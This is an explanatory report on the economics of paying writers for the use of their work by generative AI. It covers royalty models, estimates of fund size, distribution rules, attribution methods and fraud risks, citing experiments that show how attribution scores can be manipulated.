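Suppose the stock is 1,000 works, so 15 new ones a month keep it fresh. If AI discourages creators and they produce only 11.8 a month, f falls to 0.786 and AI loses about 11 percent of its value. If owners also withdraw 2 percent of the stock, the total loss rises to 16 percent. The benefit to society falls faster than A, because a worse product has fewer users and each of them gets less from it.

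A royalty can pay for the missing works. The money available is

F = (1 − t) × r × R

where R is AI companies' revenue, r is the royalty rate and t is the share that goes on overhead. With invented figures, if revenue is $100 a month, the royalty is 10 percent and overhead takes a tenth of it, the pool is $9. If each additional work costs $3 to produce, the pool pays for three of the 3.2 missing ones. A rate of 10.7 percent would pay for all of them. Anything higher would make AI more expensive without making it more useful, so the best rate is the lowest one that restores the flow.

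Peukert then put real data into the model. The value of AI to users comes from an experiment that offered Americans money to give it up, which implied a benefit of about $97 billion a year. Overhead is the 10 percent average of a sample of European collecting societies. He compared several policies, with these results in billions of dollars a year:

| Policy | Users' benefit | AI companies' income | Creators' income after costs | Overhead | Total welfare |
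|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | 96.7 | 2.3 | 0.003 | 0.2 | 98.8 |
| Licensing market | 54.9 | 1.3 | 32.2 | 3.8 | 84.6 |
| Exception without payment | | | | | 79.8 |
| Exception with opt-outs | | | | | 73.9 |

Under the statutory licence, creators receive about $2.2 billion and spend almost all of it producing the additional works, which leaves them $3 million in total. Peukert regards this as the purpose of the scheme, since users would have to pay for anything more and it would bring no further benefit. A writer might reasonably object that the best policy for society gives her almost nothing beyond her costs.

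Peukert warns that the figures illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice. The study mostly leaves aside whether EU law would allow the licence, according to Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework*.

### The royalty rate behind the results

Peukert's figures imply that the best royalty is about half of AI revenue, though he calls it "modest". Overhead is $243 million, or 10 percent of gross royalties, so gross royalties are $2.43 billion. AI companies keep another $2.3 billion, which makes the royalty 51 percent of the $4.73 billion total. Putting his published parameters into his formulas gives 52 percent and reproduces the reported income of AI companies and creators. British commercial radio stations pay PRS at most about a tenth of that rate.

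The rate is high because Peukert set AI companies' American revenue at roughly $2.25 billion a year, about as much as the missing works cost. AI revenue has since grown greatly. If that revenue were ten times larger and the works cost the same, a royalty of about 10 percent would be enough.

In the model, users pay nearly all of the 52 percent royalty because AI companies compete so hard that they have almost no profit to give up. The royalty roughly doubles the price of AI, while the companies' own income falls by less than 3 percent compared with a world in which the stock of human writing stayed fresh for free.

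By the same arithmetic, the licensing market's overhead of $3.8 billion implies gross royalties of $38 billion. AI companies keep only $1.3 billion, so royalties take about 97 percent of revenue, which is a very strange split. Peukert faults licensing markets for high transaction costs and patchy coverage, but these hardly matter in his calibration, where more than 99 percent of rightsholders join once the royalty reaches 3 percent. The market does badly because rightsholders bargain as if they were one seller and make AI too expensive.

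In practice, hardly any AI developers have bought a voluntary licence. Peukert's comparison therefore illustrates the risk of a collecting society with unlimited power over price, but it does not reliably predict what happens if governments leave licensing to the market.

The totals also seem to subtract overhead twice, once from creators' income and again from total welfare. Correcting this would cut the statutory licence's lead over the licensing market from $14.2 billion to about $10.6 billion. The published formulas give a users' benefit under the statutory licence closer to $93 billion than the reported $96.7 billion. Neither discrepancy changes the ranking.

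### Whether the money would bring back the missing works

Peukert assumes that every dollar left after overhead pays for work that wouldn't otherwise exist. No existing scheme comes close. PRS and VG WORT pay for old work as well as new, and publishers can spend their share on anything.

If only half of the pool led to additional work, the royalty in his calibration would have to rise from 52 to about 69 percent, and if only a quarter did, to about 82 percent. A rule that reserved the money for new work would therefore help the scheme as much as a large increase in the rate.

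In the model, creators also respond strongly to money. Each additional work costs almost the same as the last, so doubling the money nearly doubles the number of works. This may be roughly right for freelance articles, because an editor with a bigger budget can commission more. It seems less likely for novels, because a novelist can't start producing three books a year at the same cost each.

Peukert took the 21.4 percent fall in output from the Unsplash study. Covering photographers' costs wouldn't necessarily bring back those who stopped out of resentment. The figure for the cost of a work comes from a study of music, which put the fixed cost of a song at $1.14 in 2011, or $1.64 after inflation. Neither study measures what it costs a newspaper to investigate a hospital or a novelist to write for two years.

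Even the $2.2 billion total is not really an estimate of what creators need, because the model has no count of actual works. It sets the stock of works at 404, the same number that describes users' willingness to pay, so that the two fit on one scale. Replacing 1.5 percent of that stock each month takes about six units, and AI removes 21.4 percent of them. At $1.64 each, the missing units cost about $2.1, which the model treats as billions of dollars a year. A different scale would change both the total and the royalty.

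### Whether AI gets worse without new text

At a loss of 1.5 percent a month, the stock loses half its usefulness in just under four years. Peukert bases this rate on evidence that training data loses half its value over three to five years in language models, and over five to ten years in scientific literature. In his news-recommendation experiment, data on readers' clicks lost half its value in 17 hours.

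The best royalty depends heavily on how quickly work is assumed to lose value. The calibration assumes that before AI, creators produced just enough to replace what went stale. If work takes more than about five years to lose half its value, creators' reduced output is still enough to replace what goes stale, and the best royalty is zero. The range for science is almost entirely above five years. The case for paying novelists because AI needs new novels is even weaker than the case for science.

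With Peukert's other inputs unchanged, the licence is better than a free exception if losing a fifth of new works makes AI at least about 1.2 percent less useful. The threshold is this low because users in the model benefit so much from AI that even a tiny improvement is worth more than the whole cost of paying creators.

This also explains his advice to err towards a higher rate. By his formulas, setting the royalty 12 percentage points too high costs society about $0.2 billion a year, because the extra money users pay mostly moves from one group to another. Setting it 12 points too low costs about $8 billion, because AI becomes less useful to everyone. The advice holds only if new works keep AI useful and the royalty pays for them.

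Peukert's formula also doesn't separate training from retrieval. A chatbot can look up this morning's news without having been trained on it, so a licence that covers only training would miss much of the value of new reporting.

Peukert's formula also implies a large loss from withdrawn works. If owners removed a random 10 percent of the stock, AI's value would fall by 26 percent. Yet he reviews evidence that extra data brings diminishing returns, which suggests that removing a little of a very large collection should do much less damage. He chose the formula's exponent because the works that owners withhold differ from the rest, and estimated it from a collection of images. That exponent may overstate how much opt-outs reduce AI's value for text, where many publications cover the same subjects.

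### How a dominant buyer underpays original writers

Dai and colleagues model a market in which many creators sell to a single AI company, which sets the price. Creators own their work and negotiation costs nothing, but creators still produce too little because the company profits more by buying less at a lower price.

Suppose an hour of an original writer's work adds $100 to the value of a company's model. She would work the first hour for very little, but the minimum she would accept for another hour rises steadily and reaches $100 after ten. Society would gain most if she worked ten hours. If the company paid $100 an hour, she would work all ten, but the company would make no profit. If it paid $50, she would work five, and it would make $250. Any other hourly rate would earn it less.

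Now take a writer whose articles mostly repeat what others have written. The first part of her work is worth a lot to the company, but the value of each further hour drops quickly. The company has less to gain from squeezing her, because she does so little even in the ideal case. In a simplified numerical version of the model, the two writers compare as follows:

| | Original writer | Imitative writer |
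|---|---|---|
| Best number of hours for society | 10 | 2 |
| Hours the AI company pays for | 5 | 1.6 |
| Hourly pay | $50 | $16 |
| Hours worked as a share of the best number | 50 percent | 79 percent |

Dai and colleagues call this an "originality penalty". The original writer still earns more per hour, but the dominant buyer discourages a larger share of the work she ought to be doing. The 50 and 79 percent figures are general results for the two extremes, and the other numbers are illustrative.

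The penalty grows over time if the company can't tell the two kinds of writer apart and must pay both the same rate. As AI makes imitative text easier to produce, more of it arrives and each piece is worth less, so the company won't raise the common rate to attract original writers. In the model's extreme case, if nine imitators respond to the price for every original writer, the price can't exceed a tenth of the most that a unit of original work could add. Original writers with better options then leave. The researchers acknowledge that this wouldn't happen if the company could pay each type separately. AI companies that hire doctors to write training examples already do something like this.

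Two features of the model make its predictions too pessimistic. Creators have no readers or other customers, so they write nothing if the AI company pays nothing, whereas a novelist who sells books has other reasons to continue. The model also has only one AI company, so no competitor can offer the original writer $60 an hour. Competition between buyers would narrow the gap, although a publisher in a country with only one interested AI company is still close to the situation Dai and colleagues describe.

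### What a collecting society would need to know

The proposed remedy is a body that bargains for all creators at once. Existing collecting societies serve mainly to reduce negotiation costs, but this one would also counter the buyer's power and pay creators according to what their work adds.

An hourly rate alone can't do this. In the example, a rate of $100 gets the writer to work ten hours but hands her the whole $1,000 of value, so the AI company gains nothing and has no reason to take part. The society therefore combines the rate with a fixed sum. Suppose its overhead is $50 and the two sides have equal bargaining power:

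1. The writer's ten hours create $1,000 of value and cost her $500. After overhead, $450 is left to share.
2. The society offers her $100 an hour minus a fixed $275, so she receives $725 and is $225 better off.
3. The AI company pays the society $775 for work worth $1,000, so it also gains $225.

The writer still earns $100 for her last hour, so she works all ten. The fixed sum only changes how the two sides divide the gain. With many writers, the society would give more of the writers' share of the gain to those whose work adds more to the whole.

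To set these payments, the society has to know each writer's costs, originality, effort and what she could earn elsewhere. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume full information and call their proposal a starting point. No society has anything close to this information. PRS, for example, can't say exactly how many people heard a song on the radio, let alone what it cost to write. The model is a good argument for collective bargaining, but it doesn't show that a real society, dividing money by page views or book registrations, would reward originality.

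The researchers also leave open whether membership should be compulsory. An AI company could try to lure the most original writers out of the society with better offers, as it can with members of the Internet Licensing Collective. Setting the price would also get harder if AI companies became the main customers for writing, because the society could no longer refer to a separate market price, such as what readers pay for books and articles.

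Chaimanowong proposes a way to reward human work that requires less information. In that model, creators earn more per item in subjects where readers outnumber the available works, and generative AI produces many works on some subjects and few on others. A platform can pay a bonus for valuable work without detecting whether a person or a machine made it. But the model assumes that people who use AI take whatever it happens to produce. In practice, they can ask for an article on any neglected subject, so a bonus would soon attract machine-written text there too.

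### How pay for data can cost a creator her customers

Luo and colleagues model a platform that sells people's work alongside an AI system trained on it, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do with photographs. The platform sets one price for all the creators' work and another for AI. The model has two creators, one better than the other, and customers whose tastes lie along a line between the creators' styles. AI can match every customer's taste exactly.

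The table restates their illustrative case with 1,000 customers and prices in dollars. A customer with exactly the right taste would pay up to $70 for the better creator's work and $40 for the weaker creator's. Once AI has learned from both, its work is worth $55 to every customer. Creators receive 30 percent of the sales of their own work. In the third column, they also share 30 percent of AI sales equally.

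| | Before AI | AI without pay for data | AI with pay for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of AI content | | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's customers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Better creator's customers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI customers | | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
| Better creator's income | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |
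| Platform's income | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |
| Customers' net benefit | $9,813 | $6,209 | $281 |

If the platform doesn't pay for data, it has to protect the weaker creator's sales, because her leaving would remove her training data and make the AI much worse. Staying costs her $516, so the platform keeps the price of creators' work at $35.10, which brings her just enough customers to cover her costs.

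Once the platform pays for data, the creator would stay even without customers, so the platform no longer needs her to have an audience. It can raise the price of creators' work to $62.50, which is more than anyone would pay for hers. All her customers then switch to AI, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

She is also much richer. Both creators gain, and so does society, because AI suits more customers' tastes. The customers lose nearly all their benefit because the platform charges them exactly what AI is worth to them. The platform would rather not pay for data in this case, so a law requiring payment would change its behavior. If AI's value rose by another $15, even the better creator would lose her last customers, and each creator would earn $10,500 from data alone.

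Some of the model's extensions soften this result. If prompting the AI takes a lot of effort, the weaker creator regains customers. In the example, this happens once the effort feels equivalent to paying more than about $36. Paying creators according to how much their data improves the AI could also affect the result, because a displaced creator whose work adds little might no longer earn enough to stay.

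In the model, each creator's quality is fixed, and the weaker creator never decides whether to make something new. This is an important limitation for questions about sustaining new writing, because the model can show that she remains a supplier of data but not that she keeps producing work worth reading. A real writer who lost all her readers might do the minimum needed to collect the payment, or she might use the money to write something more ambitious.

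Her large income also depends on there being only two creators. The pool for data in the example is $15,263. An equal share would cover her $516 of costs only if there were no more than 29 creators. Most collecting societies divide their money among thousands of people, and many of those payments would be too small to replace lost sales.

The mechanism applies less well to books and newspapers than to stock photos. OpenAI doesn't set the price of a novel, so paying the novelist wouldn't let it raise that price and drive readers to ChatGPT. A company that both sold books and trained AI on them would fit the model better. A licence fee paid through an independent society would also leave publishers free to set their own prices, although AI could still take their readers by being cheaper or more convenient.

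### What would decide between the models

In both Peukert's model and that of Luo and colleagues, users bear much of the cost of paying creators. The models differ on how payment affects creators' other work: Peukert assumes that a royalty restores their output, whereas Luo and colleagues show that it can remove creators' reason to keep their customers. A rise in creators' income alone would fit both models. Comparing sales and new uploads before and after a stock-photo site began paying creators for training data would help distinguish them, especially if the site's prices for human work changed at the same time.

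Peukert's model and the one by Dai and colleagues differ on who has the power to set prices. Creators in Peukert's licensing market take nearly all the revenue, while the AI company in the other model pays for half the original writing that should be produced. The second model is much closer to most writers' current experience. Confidential prices make it hard to test which model fits large publishers, but a regulator could find out how many AI companies bid for the same archive and whether a second bidder raised the price. If it did, competition policy might help writers as much as a new collecting society would.

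*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) challenges the case for licensing itself. Gans assumes that there are too many works for AI companies and copyright owners to negotiate over. He finds that deciding cases afterwards, as courts do under fair use, can produce more expected welfare than either full copyright or none. This only partly conflicts with Peukert's ranking, because Peukert compares fixed rules and doesn't include a court that can tell harmful uses from harmless ones. Researchers could also measure how well courts can do that, and at what cost.

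AI developers could settle much of the argument about freshness by running experiments Peukert proposes, in which they train otherwise identical models with and without particular kinds of data. Leaving out the last two years of news and, separately, the last two years of novels would show how much each contributes. The experiments should also test models with retrieval, because a model that can look up recent articles may lose little by having older training data. The results would probably justify paying different rates for news and fiction, though none of the three main economic models sets separate rates by genre.

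How writers respond to money is harder to measure, but VG WORT's web scheme offers a way to study it. A text with 1,510 visits has usually earned its author a payment, while one with 1,490 has earned nothing, and the two authors are probably much alike. Researchers could compare how much such authors wrote the following year. A single payment of about €30 is unlikely to change anyone's plans, so the study would need authors with many texts close to the threshold.

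## How large a fund for writers could be and how it could be shared

Peukert's model is based on the assumption that AI companies earned only a few billion dollars a year in the United States. Anthropic alone took in $16.96 billion worldwide between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI told investors that it had $10 billion in revenue in the same quarter, The Information reports in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. A small percentage of these revenues would raise far more than any existing scheme for text. The amount each writer received would depend mostly on how many people shared the fund.

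### From AI revenue to a writer's payment

At the last quarter's rate, Anthropic and OpenAI would together bring in $108 billion of revenue a year. Their annualised figures are higher, at $81 billion for Anthropic at the end of October and, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), $50 billion for OpenAI a month later. Anthropic gets its figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, so one busy month can inflate it.

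The calculation below starts from a round $100 billion. It leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta, whose AI income is hard to separate from their advertising and software sales. It covers an imaginary American fund, because the United States has usable counts of writers and their earnings, and it makes five further assumptions:

1. Half of the revenue, $50 billion, comes from American customers. Alphabet and Microsoft each earn about half of their revenue there.
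2. Overhead takes 10 percent, as at ASCAP.
3. Text receives half of the remainder. The other half goes to music, pictures, film and software.
4. Writers and publishers split the text money equally.
5. The fund owes foreign writers as much as American writers receive from similar funds abroad.

Programmers could also claim a share of the fund, because copyright law treats computer programs as literary works. Their claim would be strong, since MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI to coding and other white-collar tasks.

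| | 1 percent royalty | 5 percent royalty | 10 percent royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross royalties | $500 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| After overhead | $450 million | $2.25 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Text's half | $225 million | $1.125 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Writers' half of the text money | $112.5 million | $563 million | $1.125 billion |

(After overhead, the 5 percent royalty happens to raise about the $2.2 billion that creators receive in Peukert's model.)

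The next table divides the money in three ways. The figure of 100 million people in the first row is a guess at how many Americans have posted a review, a comment or an article in public. According to American labour statistics, there are about 50,000 reporters and journalists and roughly 150,000 writers and authors, some of whom write advertisements or company documents. In the last row, all the text money goes to news publishers in proportion to the number of journalists they employ, so the split between writers and publishers is left out.

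| Who shares the money | Recipients | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who publishes text | 100 million | $1.13 | $5.63 | $11.25 |
| Professional authors and journalists | 200,000 | $563 | $2,813 | $5,625 |
| Newsrooms, per journalist | 50,000 | $4,500 | $22,500 | $45,000 |

Paying everyone equally would be pointless at any of these rates. The administrator of the Anthropic settlement expects to spend $31 per title, nearly three times the largest payment in the first row.

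In an Authors Guild survey, the median full-time American author earned $20,000 in 2022 from books and related work such as teaching and talks. The professionals' payment under a 5 percent royalty would add 14 percent to that, equal to the pay for about 94 hours of writing at $30 an hour. Matching the whole $20,000 would take a royalty of about 36 percent, just above the top of the range in the Mather Economics estimate that Guaglione reported.

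A reporter on the American median salary of about $60,000 costs an employer perhaps $80,000 with benefits and payroll taxes. The newsroom formula at 5 percent would cover 28 percent of that, a larger share than Google's money covers in Canada, but book authors would get nothing.

### The assumption that matters most

Each row below changes only one assumption from the main calculation, in which a professional receives $2,813. The last column gives the resulting payment.

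| Assumption | Value used | Plausible range | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI revenue | $50 billion | $30 billion to $80 billion | $1,688 to $4,500 |
| Royalty rate | 5 percent | 1 to 10 percent | $563 to $5,625 |
| Overhead | 10 percent | 30 to 5 percent | $2,188 to $2,969 |
| Text's share | Half | A quarter to three-quarters | $1,406 to $4,219 |
| Writers' share of the text money | Half | 39 to 67 percent | $2,194 to $3,769 |
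| Number of recipients | 200,000 | 100 million to 50,000 | $5.63 to $11,250 |

The payment varies by a factor of 2,000 depending on the number of recipients, and by a factor of ten depending on the royalty rate. Overhead hardly matters by comparison, although it gets a lot of attention in arguments about collecting societies. This holds even across the range of 5 to 30 percent that News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101* (2025) cites.

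The payment per writer also depends on how the fund defines "professional". ALCS has more than 130,000 members in the UK, which has about a fifth of America's population. If the same share of Americans joined the fund, 650,000 people would each get $865. A fund could require evidence of recent earnings from writing, but this would exclude people starting their careers, who may need the money most.

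Revenue could also change quickly. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) estimates that the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. If it reached $250 billion, a 2 percent royalty would raise as much as 5 percent does here. But OpenAI's revenue has been flat since September, and Anthropic has warned investors that its growth may slow sharply. The fund could keep a reserve so that payments to writers wouldn't fall as soon as AI companies' revenue did.

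The companies differ greatly in how easily they could afford the charge. In the third quarter, a 5 percent royalty on half of Anthropic's revenue would have cost the company about $424 million and increased its $567 million operating loss by three-quarters. OpenAI would have owed $250 million, less than 2 percent of the $13.5 billion operating loss that Landymore reports.

### What each distribution rule rewards

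Suppose four recipients are to share $10,000. A novelist has just published a 100,000-word novel, which had 5,000 readers this year. A dead author's estate owns 20 old novels of the same length, which had 45,000 readers. A reporter wrote 50 articles of 1,000 words each and had 100,000 readers. A website owner posted 1,000 how-to guides years ago, also of 1,000 words each, and they still attract 50,000 readers. AI systems fetched the novel 10 times, the estate's books 190 times, the articles 6,000 times and the guides 3,800 times.

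| Rule | Novelist | Estate | Reporter | Website owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per work | $9 | $187 | $467 | $9,337 |
| Per word | $317 | $6,349 | $159 | $3,175 |
| By readership | $250 | $2,250 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| By retrieval | $10 | $190 | $6,000 | $3,800 |
| Grants for new work | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |

Paying per work is simple, but it encourages people to split long pieces into short ones. Paying per word rewards padding and gives almost nothing to poets. Under either rule, most of the money goes to writing that has accumulated over the years, and with these numbers the novelist and the reporter together get less than 5 percent.

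Sharing the fund by readership favours text that people want, but it also sends most of the money to writers who already earn the most from sales or advertising, unless the fund limits what one person can receive.

Payment by retrieval suits news, and some companies already use a version of it. ProRata, an AI search company, shows advertisements beside its answers and gives half of the revenue to the publishers whose content contributed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn’t Going to Pay for Content, Part Two* (2026). Novelists would earn little from this method because people seldom ask a chatbot to look something up in a new novel.

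In *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, Pachal (2026) argues that AI companies should also pay for the library behind their answers. He has a point, because an assistant is more useful if it can retrieve a rarely needed article when somebody needs it. PRS used similar reasoning when it based half of its BBC allocation on how many people could have listened. But a fee for the library would go largely to owners of big archives, so it would support new work less than a fee for each retrieval would.

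Societies also need a rule for distributing money that arrives without data. The distribution rules of ALCS (2026) include one for a small source of foreign income, copies made for readers with disabilities. If the foreign society sends no data, the board may distribute the money on any "clear and equitable basis". An AI fund would probably need a similar rule for most of the money it collects for training.

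### Measuring a text's contribution to a model

Paying each writer for what her text added to the model is hard, though it might seem fairer. In principle, a developer could retrain the model without her book and measure how much worse it got, but doing this for millions of books is too expensive. The method can also give odd results. If two newspapers report the same fact, removing only one of them changes nothing, so each would earn zero even if the fact is worth $100 to the developer.

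Economists have a standard solution, the Shapley value, which averages what a work adds over every order in which the works could have arrived. In this example, each newspaper comes first in half the orders and adds $100 only then, so each earns $50. But an exact answer for just 20 books would require valuing about a million models, each trained on a different subset of the books. *Content ARCs* (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, 2025) concludes that neither Shapley-based methods nor hidden watermarks scale to the billions of items in a modern training set. Methods that need less computation look for training items that resemble the output, but resemblance doesn't prove that an item caused the output.

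Researchers have also developed shortcuts that use the model's internal numbers. Two of these, TRAK and LoGra, compare how training on a passage would adjust those numbers with how training on a piece of generated text would adjust them. If the two adjustments are similar, the methods count the passage as an influence on the generated text.

*FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) found a serious flaw in using these scores for payment. Once a model has learned a passage well, the passage requires only a small adjustment to the model, so its score can fall. A developer could therefore pay less for books by training harder on them. It could lower its payments further by making the model partly forget books it can use for free, which raises those books' scores.

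They tested this on a small model trained on 20 popular out-of-copyright books. They treated 15 of the books as if their authors were due payment and the other five as free, and repeated the experiment with five different selections. They then had the model continue 200 prompts and divided each dollar among the training passages with the highest scores.

| What the developer does | Accuracy at predicting the next token in the authors' books | Authors' share of $1 under TRAK | Under LoGra |
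|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 68.1 percent | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Trains further on the authors' books | 60.5 percent | $0.65 | $0.67 |
| Also makes the model forget the free books slightly | 58.0 percent | $0.47 | $0.61 |
| Also makes it forget them more strongly | 48.4 percent | $0.26 | $0.60 |

The output still sounded like the authors. An AI judge matched it to the right book 67 percent of the time before the changes and 82 percent after the strongest version of them. In a separate demonstration with the *Star Wars* screenplay, George Lucas's payment for a passage about Luke and the Death Star fell from 45 cents to 10 cents.

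The loss of accuracy weakens the result, since a company is unlikely to sell a model that predicts text so much worse just to save on royalties. The experiment also doesn't show whether the trick works on a commercial model thousands of times larger, and LoGra held up much better than TRAK. Even so, a payment method whose results can shift by a third with ordinary training choices is not ready to be used to set anyone's income. An author couldn't tell whether her payment fell because the model used her book less or because an engineer changed a setting.

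A fund could remove much of the temptation to favour free books by fixing the developer's total payment first. In the experiment, the developer saved every dollar that the scores moved to free books. If the developer instead owes 5 percent of its revenue whatever the scores are, it saves nothing by favouring one book over another. Similarly, a company that pays for each article it retrieves has a reason to choose free sources, and a blanket licence would remove that reason. The Indian committee's discount for developers that use their own material would bring the temptation back.

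### Claims for machine-written text

Anyone can now produce unlimited text, which is a further problem for every rule that counts text. If a fifth person joined the earlier example with 10,000 machine-written pages, the per-work rule would give that person $9,033 and cut the novelist's share from $9 to 90 cents.

Music services already face this problem. In 2024 American prosecutors accused Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, of taking more than $10 million in royalties by using automated accounts to play hundreds of thousands of machine-made songs. According to the indictment, Smith calculated that 1,040 accounts each playing 636 songs a day, at half a cent per play, would earn about $3,300 a day. Spreading the plays over so many songs kept any one song from looking suspicious.

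The French streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully machine-made tracks a day, roughly a third of new uploads. These tracks attracted about 0.5 percent of plays, and Deezer judged up to 70 percent of those plays fraudulent. Machine-made music therefore took little money from a system that pays by plays, whereas it would have taken about a third of the money for new uploads under a system that paid per track.

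Faking readers may be even more tempting. A web text that earns €30 from VG WORT for 1,500 visits brings in 2 cents a visit, about four times what Smith expected per play. Fraudsters would have less reason to fake retrievals if each question to a chatbot cost them more than the royalty it earned, so a fund should probably ignore retrievals by free accounts or give them less weight.

Software that tries to detect machine-written text can't settle claims by itself. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 10,000 of them submit machine-written work. A detector that flags 90 percent of those 10,000 and 2 percent of the honest writers would flag 10,800 people, of whom 1,800 would be innocent. Digital signatures also have limits. Balan and colleagues describe a standard called C2PA, which attaches a signed record to a file showing who made it and with what tools. The record can prove who signed an essay,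 but not whether the signer copied it from a chatbot. Many websites also strip such records from the files people upload.

A fund could check claimants more easily than it could check their texts. It could require a tax number, a bank account in the same name and evidence that the claimant works as a writer, such as a publishing contract or invoices. Claimants could sign a declaration, and those who lied would have to repay the money and be banned. Staff could also ask a random sample of claimants for drafts and notes. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation doubts that Indian societies could verify authorship for every registrant. It is probably right about millions of registrants, but checking a few thousand of 200,000 claims a year seems manageable.

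Limiting each person's payment would also help prevent fraud. If the limit were $5,000, nobody could collect more than that by submitting a million pages, and a fraudster would need multiple false identities to do so.

Many honest writers now use AI, so banning its use would be unfair as well as unenforceable. The fund could instead follow the US Copyright Office's position that a person who uses AI as a tool keeps the copyright in what she contributes, but a prompt alone doesn't normally make someone the author of the output. Under that test, a reporter who has a model transcribe interviews would qualify, and someone who asks a model for 300 travel guides and uploads them would not. Cases in between are harder, such as a novelist who has a model draft each chapter and then rewrites it. Paying per person makes those cases less important, because the fund only has to decide whether she is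 a working writer, not how much of each page is hers.

The safest way to avoid claims for machine-written text would be to pay only for text published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Anthropic settlement almost entirely avoids this problem because the text it covers was published before then. But a fund with that rule would pay nothing for new writing.

### Rules that pay for new writing

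The simplest way to favour new work is to count only recent publications. If the readership rule in the earlier example excluded anything more than two years old, the estate and the website owner would get nothing, while the reporter's payment would rise to $9,524 and the novelist's to $476. Books would need a separate pool, because news attracts far more readers per hour of work than books do. They would also need a longer time limit, because many readers find them years after publication.

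A one-off payment for each new book, like the one VG WORT makes to academics, is easier to administer and predict. The amount could be the same for every book that meets a basic standard, such as a publisher's contract or a minimum number of sales. Writers could then take the payment into account before starting a book, provided the amount didn't change much from year to year. For journalism, paying publishers for each additional reporter would produce more new work per dollar than paying them for every reporter already on staff, though publishers might time their hiring to collect the money.

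Unlike these payments, grants arrive before the work is done. At a 5 percent royalty, writers would receive $563 million, enough for 18,750 grants of $30,000 a year before subtracting the cost of choosing the winners. That is about one grant for every 11 professional writers. Each grant would exceed the median full-time author's yearly income from writing.

Committees that award grants tend to prefer applicants they have heard of. A fund could reduce that bias by having readers reject only the weak applications and then choosing winners from the rest by lottery. The fund could then more easily measure whether the grants led to new work by comparing the winners with the applicants who lost the lottery, since only chance would separate the two groups. If the winners published no more than the others, the fund's managers would have good reason to spend the money differently.
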